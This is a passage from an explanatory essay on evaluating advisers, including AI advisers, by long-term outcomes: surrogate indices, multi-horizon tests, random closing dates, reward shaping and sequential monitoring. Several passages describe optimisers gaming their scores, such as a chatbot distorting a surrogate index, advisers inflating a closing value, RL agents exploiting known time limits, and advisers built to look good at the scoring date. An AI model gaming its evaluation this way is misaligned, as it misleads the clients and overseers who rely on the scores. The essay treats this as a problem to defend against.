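A chatbot trained on immediate ratings, like the one in the shopping study, can make a surrogate index unreliable in the same way. A scorer who uses such an index as a closing value faces the same risk if the adviser can influence the index's inputs.

There is little direct evidence on how much damage such training does in practice. *Evaluating for the long term* cites a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues that chose a policy by optimising a surrogate index and compared it with one chosen using the real long-term outcomes. The results were similar, but the comparison had too little statistical power to rule out an important difference. The damage probably depends a lot on how many options the optimiser has. An optimiser that chooses which customers get a discount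 has little room to game the index, while a language model can try almost any wording.

### Indices on online platforms

Online companies have tested surrogates on far more trials than welfare researchers have. *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a way to audit early metrics, describes an evaluation at Netflix covering 1,098 versions of the product in 200 experiments. Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the 63-day results in 95% of cases. When the index recommended launching a change, the later results supported the launch 79% of the time.

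Those two figures are consistent if the index seldom recommends a launch. If both count the same decisions, mistaken launches make up at most 5% of all the changes, and since 21% of recommended launches were mistaken, the index recommended at most about 24% of the changes. The 95% therefore comes largely from changes the index was right not to recommend, and the 79% is more relevant to someone deciding what to launch.

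The specialists at the workshop mostly agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. They thought reversals are overrepresented in published examples because they make interesting papers. They also found that it is often hard to find a better surrogate than the short-run effect on the outcome of interest, at least for deciding whether to launch. The Riverside results make this less surprising, since the early average exaggerated the effect but always had the right sign.

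The exceptions tend to involve content quality, prices, or games that get more money out of players but then lose them. For one randomly chosen group of users, Facebook switched off some of the rules that lowered the ranking of poor content, including clickbait. After a month, this group was more active by most measures and was shown about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, it was less active than other users. YouTube ran the opposite kind of test, ranking "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

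These are the changes an optimiser would be most likely to find, since clickbait is an easy way to raise early activity. So low reversal rates among changes designed by people are only modest reassurance about a system that searches for whatever raises the early number. The evidence on ordinary changes is also incomplete, because companies usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, which makes the long-running ones an unusual sample. *Evaluating for the long term* suggests that tweaks to a chatbot's model or instructions may raise a similar problem, but gives no long-run results for them.

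The older data can also mislead if they don't come from experiments. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily this week and will probably still use it next year, so early use predicts later use even if a change that increases early use has no lasting effect. In a 21-month trial of advertising on Pandora, a music service, many methods using non-experimental data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its sign wrong.

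*Many Hands Make Light Work* avoids some of these problems by learning from earlier experiments instead of individual users. The method selects the old experiments whose effects in the first few weeks look most like the new one's, then fits a regression that predicts their later effects from their early ones. If effects of a certain kind usually halve by the later date, the regression can capture this. It can also allow for treatments that continue after the early measurements, because the old treatments continued too.

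The researchers tried this method on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company, using up to 20 days of data to predict effects on day 55. Adding the control group's outcomes to the early effects did not significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.36), which supports their decision to use effects alone. The method assumes that the new experiment resembles some of the old ones, so it has no good match for an experiment unlike any before it, such as the first programme to send a notification every seven days.

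Such methods need many long experiments, which few companies have. A regression with six early measurements needs at least six completed experiments, and in practice many more. Chance can also make early gains appear to predict late ones across many experiments with weak effects. If a treatment group happens to contain more keen users, its activity will look higher both early and late, even when the treatment does nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and run the regression on the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other, so that the same users don't influence both measurements.

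## Methods for scoring that do not hinge on one date

A surrogate index predicts the result at one late date. A scorer can avoid relying on a single date by measuring at several dates, drawing the closing date at random, adding a closing value, or continuing to score after publishing a ranking. Each method fixes a different problem and has its own weaknesses.

### Scoring at several dates

The simplest method is to publish each advisor's score at every horizon. For advisors A and B, the scores would show A ahead through month 6 and B ahead from month 7, so each client could look up the date that matters to them. In the simulated worlds that Merrill and colleagues studied, the more capable models led at the shortest horizon and trailed at the longest, which a single average over all seven horizons would have hidden.

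Real curves also cross by chance, so the scorer needs a significance test. The Diebold-Mariano test is the usual choice for comparing two forecasters at a single horizon. The scorer subtracts the first forecaster's penalty from the second's on every forecast, then divides the average difference by its standard error. The first forecaster's lead is significant at the 5% level if the result is above 1.645.

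Repeating this test at every horizon produces false winners. If two forecasters are equally good and the scorer tests 12 independent horizons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Horizons are normally correlated, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem. The results can also be hard to interpret. *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2021) compares two ways of forecasting American workers' earnings from two to 24 months ahead. One method led at most horizons, but only six of the 23 differences were significant, and at six other horizons the other method led.

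Quaedvlieg proposes two standards that cover all the horizons at once. Let μₕ be one forecaster's true average advantage at horizon h, and let the weights w add up to one. The forecaster has *uniform* superior predictive ability if

min(μ₁, μ₂, … μ_H) > 0

and *average* superior predictive ability if

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_Hμ_H > 0

To test the average, the scorer combines the differences at all horizons into one weighted figure for each period and runs an ordinary test on those figures. To test uniform superiority, the scorer runs the Diebold-Mariano test at every horizon and takes the smallest test statistic.

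It is hard to decide how large the smallest result must be. Quaedvlieg calculated the cutoff by assuming that the two forecasters tie at every horizon. Under that assumption, chance usually makes the smallest of many results negative, so the cutoff can be negative, and a forecaster can pass despite having trailed at some horizons.

Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, proved that this cutoff is too low. A forecaster that ties at just one horizon fails the uniform standard, even if it is far ahead at all the others. Its smallest result nearly always comes from the tied horizon, so that result behaves like the result of a single ordinary test. With 12 independent horizons, Quaedvlieg's assumption gives a cutoff of about −0.77. A single tied result exceeds that 78% of the time, so the test would wrongly declare uniform superiority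 that often instead of 5% of the time.

The correct cutoff is the ordinary 1.645, so the forecaster must have a significant lead at every horizon. Monschang and colleagues published this correction in 2026 in the same journal as the original test. When they reanalysed four of Quaedvlieg's economic series, most of the findings disappeared. In two of the series, Quaedvlieg had found one method uniformly better however far ahead the comparison went. With the correct cutoff, this result held only when the comparison stopped at two months.

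Requiring a lead at every date makes false winners rare, but it also misses many real ones. Suppose an advisor is truly better at 12 independent dates, by enough to give an expected test result of 2.5 at each. It has an 80% chance of passing at any one date but only a 7% chance of passing at all 12. If there were only three dates, its chance of passing at all of them would be 52%. The test of the average would almost certainly detect the lead in both cases.

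The average, however, depends on the dates and weights. With equal weights on months 1, 3, 6 and 12, A's average running total is 4.5 and B's is 2.75. With equal weights on months 3, 6, 9 and 12, A's is 2.5 and B's is 5.75. A scorer who chooses the dates after seeing the results can choose the winner. Fixing the dates in advance prevents this, but the scorer still needs a reason for the weights. One option is to ask clients when they expect to need the money, and to weight each date by the chance that a client will need it then.

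Monschang and colleagues sketch a rule that needs no weights. Applied to gains, it sorts each adviser's totals from best to worst and compares the running sums. With totals from months 3, 6, 9 and 12, the running sums are 7, 11, 12 and 10 for A and 12.5, 20.5, 24 and 23 for B, so B wins. But the rule does not account for which total came from which month, so it is unsuitable for a client who needs the money in month 3. Monschang and colleagues leave a statistical test of the rule to future work.

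Testing an average also has practical problems. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) averages the difference between two sets of GDP forecasts over eight horizons. One way of estimating the standard error gave a p-value of 19.2%, while the others gave about 5%. The test also needs results at all eight horizons, so it can't include the most recent forecasts until those with the longest horizon come due.

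A scorer who searches for periods when one forecaster did better needs a stricter cutoff. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) describes a test that searches over every starting month, ending month and horizon, and sets its cutoff to allow for the search.

### Drawing the closing date at random

Suppose the scorer stops after each month with probability p. The result of month t, written rₜ, counts only if the scorer has not stopped in any of the t − 1 months before it, which has a probability of (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹. The expected total is therefore

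r₁ + (1 − p)r₂ + (1 − p)²r₃ + …

This is a discounted total with a discount factor of 1 − p, and the average window is 1/p months. As before, B wins when the average window is longer than 6.2 months, which means p is below about 0.16.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a problem that shows the effect of a known closing date. An agent starts in a safe place where it earns nothing. At any step it can jump to another place and earn 1, but it can never leave that place, and it loses 1 on every later step. If the agent knows when the run ends, its best plan is to jump on the last step, because the run ends before it loses anything.

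A random closing date removes the incentive to follow this plan. If p is the chance that scoring stops at each step, then whenever the agent jumps, it expects to earn 1 and then lose (1 − p)/p, for a total of 2 − 1/p. At p = 0.1 the total is −8, so the agent should never jump. The chance of stopping has to stay constant. If the scorer instead picks one of 12 months with equal probability, an adviser still being scored in month 12 knows it is the last.

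Early gains still have an advantage, as they do under discounting. The deal that gains 3 now and loses 5 twelve months later becomes unattractive only when p is below about 0.042, which means an average window longer than about 24 months. If the loss took three years to arrive, the average window would have to be much longer.

A single random date also makes the score noisy. At p = 0.1, B has the higher expected total, but the scorer has a 47% chance of stopping by month 6, when A is ahead. Drawing a separate date for each client averages out most of this noise.

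### Adding a closing value

A scorer who has to stop early can estimate what comes next:

score = results in the window + estimated value at the end − estimated value at the start

In the two-adviser example, suppose the value is the client's further gains up to month 12, and the starting value is zero for both advisers. At month 3, A has a total of 7 and will lose 1 in each of the nine remaining months, so its score is 7 − 9 = −2. B has a total of −1 and will gain 1.5 a month, so its score is −1 + 13.5 = 12.5. These month 3 scores equal the advisers' full 12-month totals.

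The starting value matters when advisers inherit different positions. Suppose one manager takes over a business worth 20, earns 3 and leaves it worth 15, while another takes over one worth 5, earns 1 and leaves it worth 9. Adding earnings to final value gives scores of 18 and 10, but subtracting the starting values changes them to −2 and 5.

Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at almost the same formula while trying to speed up training. They often add small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called *reward shaping*. Badly chosen rewards can lead the agent to go round in circles collecting them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of extra reward does not change which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and adds

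γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. If an agent goes round in a circle, the increases and decreases in potential cancel when γ is 1. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any other change can alter the best behaviour unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task.

With γ at 1, the extra rewards over N steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

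because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is a closing value minus a starting value.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the potential of the state where a run stops, Φ(s_N), can change which behaviour scores best. The agent cannot affect the potential of its starting state, Φ(s₀), but its actions determine where it ends up. In his example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The state with no reward scores higher whenever the discount factor is above about 0.1. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops.

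A closing value of zero is right if the window covers everything that matters. If it doesn't, the scorer wants a closing value that can change the ranking. With a closing value of zero at month 3, A would still lead B by 7 to −1.

Pardo and colleagues make a similar distinction in training. If a task ends at the time limit, they tell the agent how much time is left. If the limit is only a convenience for training, they add the estimated value of the state the agent has reached. They tried both methods on a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. Agents that knew about a 300-step limit learned to throw themselves forward just before it, which gained distance but would have made them fall if the run had continued. An agent trained with the added value learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training runs lasted only 200.

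### When the estimate becomes the target

A rough closing value can be good enough if the advisers cannot influence it. At month 3, B trails A by 8, but B will outperform A by 22.5 over the next nine months. The month-3 score will correctly rank B above A if the closing value captures more than 36% of that later difference.

Advisors who can influence the estimate are a bigger problem. Suppose a scorer values each new customer at 10, based on past customers. An advisor tells the client to give away free trials, which cost 4 each and attract customers who will bring in only 1 each. Each trial loses the client 3 but raises the advisor's score by 6. The surrogate index has the same weakness. A closing value that counts only losses, such as the 28-day reserve Bansal and colleagues use in SMB Bench, gives an advisor less to exploit. But it also leaves out the value of a good reputation.

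Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose how much to rely on the estimate. They call the estimated value of a state h and use a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent's reward for each step becomes

r + (1 − λ)γh(next state)

and its discount factor becomes λγ. At λ = 1 the agent ignores the estimate and learns from the original rewards. At λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on the estimate for everything later. If the estimate were perfect, that would be enough to make the best long-term decisions. With an imperfect one, the agent learns faster but partly pursues the estimate instead of the real long-term reward.

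In the paper's small example, estimates based on an agent that moved at random worked better than estimates based on a short-sighted agent, even though the random agent earned less from the starting point. Its estimates worked better because they followed the same pattern across states as the true values. Similarly, a closing value can be too low for every adviser and still rank them correctly.

Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training, so the estimate matters less as the agent gains experience. A scorer can do something similar by replacing each month's estimate with the real result when it arrives.

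### Scoring old advice after publishing the ranking

A scorer who ranks A first at month 6 can keep measuring, and would rank B first at month 7. Continuing takes little extra work if clients' accounts are still available, but repeated checks are another source of false winners. If two advisers are equally good and the scorer runs a 5% test at ten equally spaced times, the chance of declaring a false winner at least once is about 19%, and with enough checks it becomes almost certain.

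Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use *confidence sequences* to estimate the average difference between two forecasters' scores so far, which can change over time. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned check. A 95% confidence sequence provides an interval for each point in time, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value at that point. The scorer can therefore check every day and stop at any time, including when the result looks good. Choe and Ramdas tried the method on baseball and weather forecasts.

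*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) explains a related method using a gambler who bets that one forecaster's average lead is greater than some value m. If the true lead is m, the gambler has no advantage and, like the unskilled fund manager, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The scorer rules out every value of m at which the gambler would have reached $20, and the largest value ruled out is the lower limit for the lead. Because the scorer can check the result at any time, the interval is wider than an ordinary one calculated at a planned date.

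Comparing advisers on rare losses takes much more data than comparing them on ordinary results. The sample size is the number of exceedances, or times when losses went past the forecast limit, as the full title of *Comparing tail forecasts* states. If one adviser's clients have a 1% chance of a serious late loss and another's have a 2% chance, a scorer needs about 2,300 clients per adviser for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few enormous losses can also make ordinary standard errors unreliable. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) adapts a test of competing forecasters for such cases and calculates the test's cutoffs from subsamples of the record.

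Revised rankings arrive after many clients have chosen an adviser. They also give the adviser no reason to behave differently if its developer has already received full payment or finished training it. Holding back part of the payment helps, though clawbacks have the limits described for fund managers. An AI adviser may also be out of service before its three-year results arrive. A scorer can still use those results to check whether the closing values estimated in month 3 ranked the old advisers correctly.

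### When a shorter horizon gives better results

All four methods try to bring later consequences into the score. Looking further ahead can also make decisions worse when data are scarce.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that learns how its world works from a limited number of observations and then plans on the basis of what it has learned. They judged its plans with a discount factor g close to 1 but let it plan with a lower factor γ. With high probability, the loss compared with the best possible plan is at most

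R(g − γ) / [(1 − g)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n]

Here R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. P is the number of policies that could be best at γ under some set of rules for how actions change the state.

The first part is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears when γ equals g. The second part is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model of the world, which grows as γ rises and shrinks as the agent gathers more observations. When γ is 0, the only policy that can be best is the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best if γ is high enough. Errors in the data can more easily make a bad policy look good when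 there are more candidates.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with g set to 0.99. They gave the agent between five and 50 short runs of experience. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data but on average stayed well below 0.99. Choosing the factor by testing plans on data held back from training did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every amount of data.

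They still judged every plan by its long-term results, so their work supports a shorter optimisation horizon, not a shorter scoring window. But noise can sometimes justify a shorter window. Suppose one adviser's true lead over another is 1 after one month, with a standard error of 1, and 2 after a year, with a standard error of 6. The one-month results would put the better adviser first 84% of the time, and the one-year results only 63%. The shorter window helps only if the same adviser is better at both dates. With A and B, more precise one-month results would make the scorer more confident in the wrong adviser.

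### A protocol for comparing two AI advisers

Suppose a trade association wants to recommend one of two AI advisers, X or Y, to small shops. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before the trial begins, the association chooses to measure each shop's total profit after 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. It weights these dates 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, based on when shops say they will need the money. It records the exact version of each adviser and commits to counting shops that close or stop following the advice. It then files the plan with an outside body so that nobody can change the dates or weights unnoticed.

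The number of shops needed for each adviser is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation between shops and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. If the weighted average has a standard deviation of $14,000 and the association cares about differences of $3,500, it needs about 250 shops for each adviser. If it required a lead at all four dates, and each lead was a quarter of the standard deviation, it might need about 420.

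The association pairs similar shops in the same town and tosses a coin to decide which gets X and which gets Y. A local recession should then affect both groups about equally. The standard errors below ignore the pairing, and accounting for it would probably make them smaller.

| $ thousand per shop | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y's lead over X | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.35 |
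| Standard error | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| Y's lead after the reserve | −1.8 | −1.3 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 2.55 |

Y wins under the registered rule because its weighted average is 2.7 standard errors ahead of X's. But X leads in month 1, and that lead is too large to be due to chance. The association still publishes the results for all four dates because a shop that needs money within a month should choose X.

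The reserve covers losses that have not happened yet. In month 1, Y advised 40 of its 250 shops to cancel maintenance on their refrigerators. An independent engineer estimates that each of these shops has a 10% chance of a $50,000 breakdown after month 12, and finds no similar risk in X's advice. The expected loss is $5,000 for each of the 40 shops, or an average of $800 across all 250. After this deduction, Y's lead is 2.0 standard errors, which is just enough to win. If the chance of a breakdown were 20%, the lead would shrink to 1.4 standard errors and the association could not name a winner. It should publish the result under both assumptions.

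Waiting for breakdowns will not settle the matter quickly. If the engineer is right, the association should expect four, but there is a 22% chance of two or fewer. Risks that nobody has identified are even harder to rule out by waiting. If none of Y's 250 shops suffers a disaster, the chance of one at any given shop could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. For a disaster that costs $500,000, that is an expected loss of $6,000 per shop, which is more than Y's lead. The association therefore needs to inspect the advice itself for such risks.

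Both developers know that the advisers are scored at month 12, so either could have designed its adviser to look good then. To discourage this, the association holds back part of the winner's fee and keeps following all 500 shops. After each month it stops with 5% probability, which gives an average of 20 more months. It publishes the updated lead every month with a confidence sequence, and pays the rest of the fee only if the winner is still ahead when it stops. If X and Y are out of service by then, the association can use the later results to improve the reserve for the next trial.
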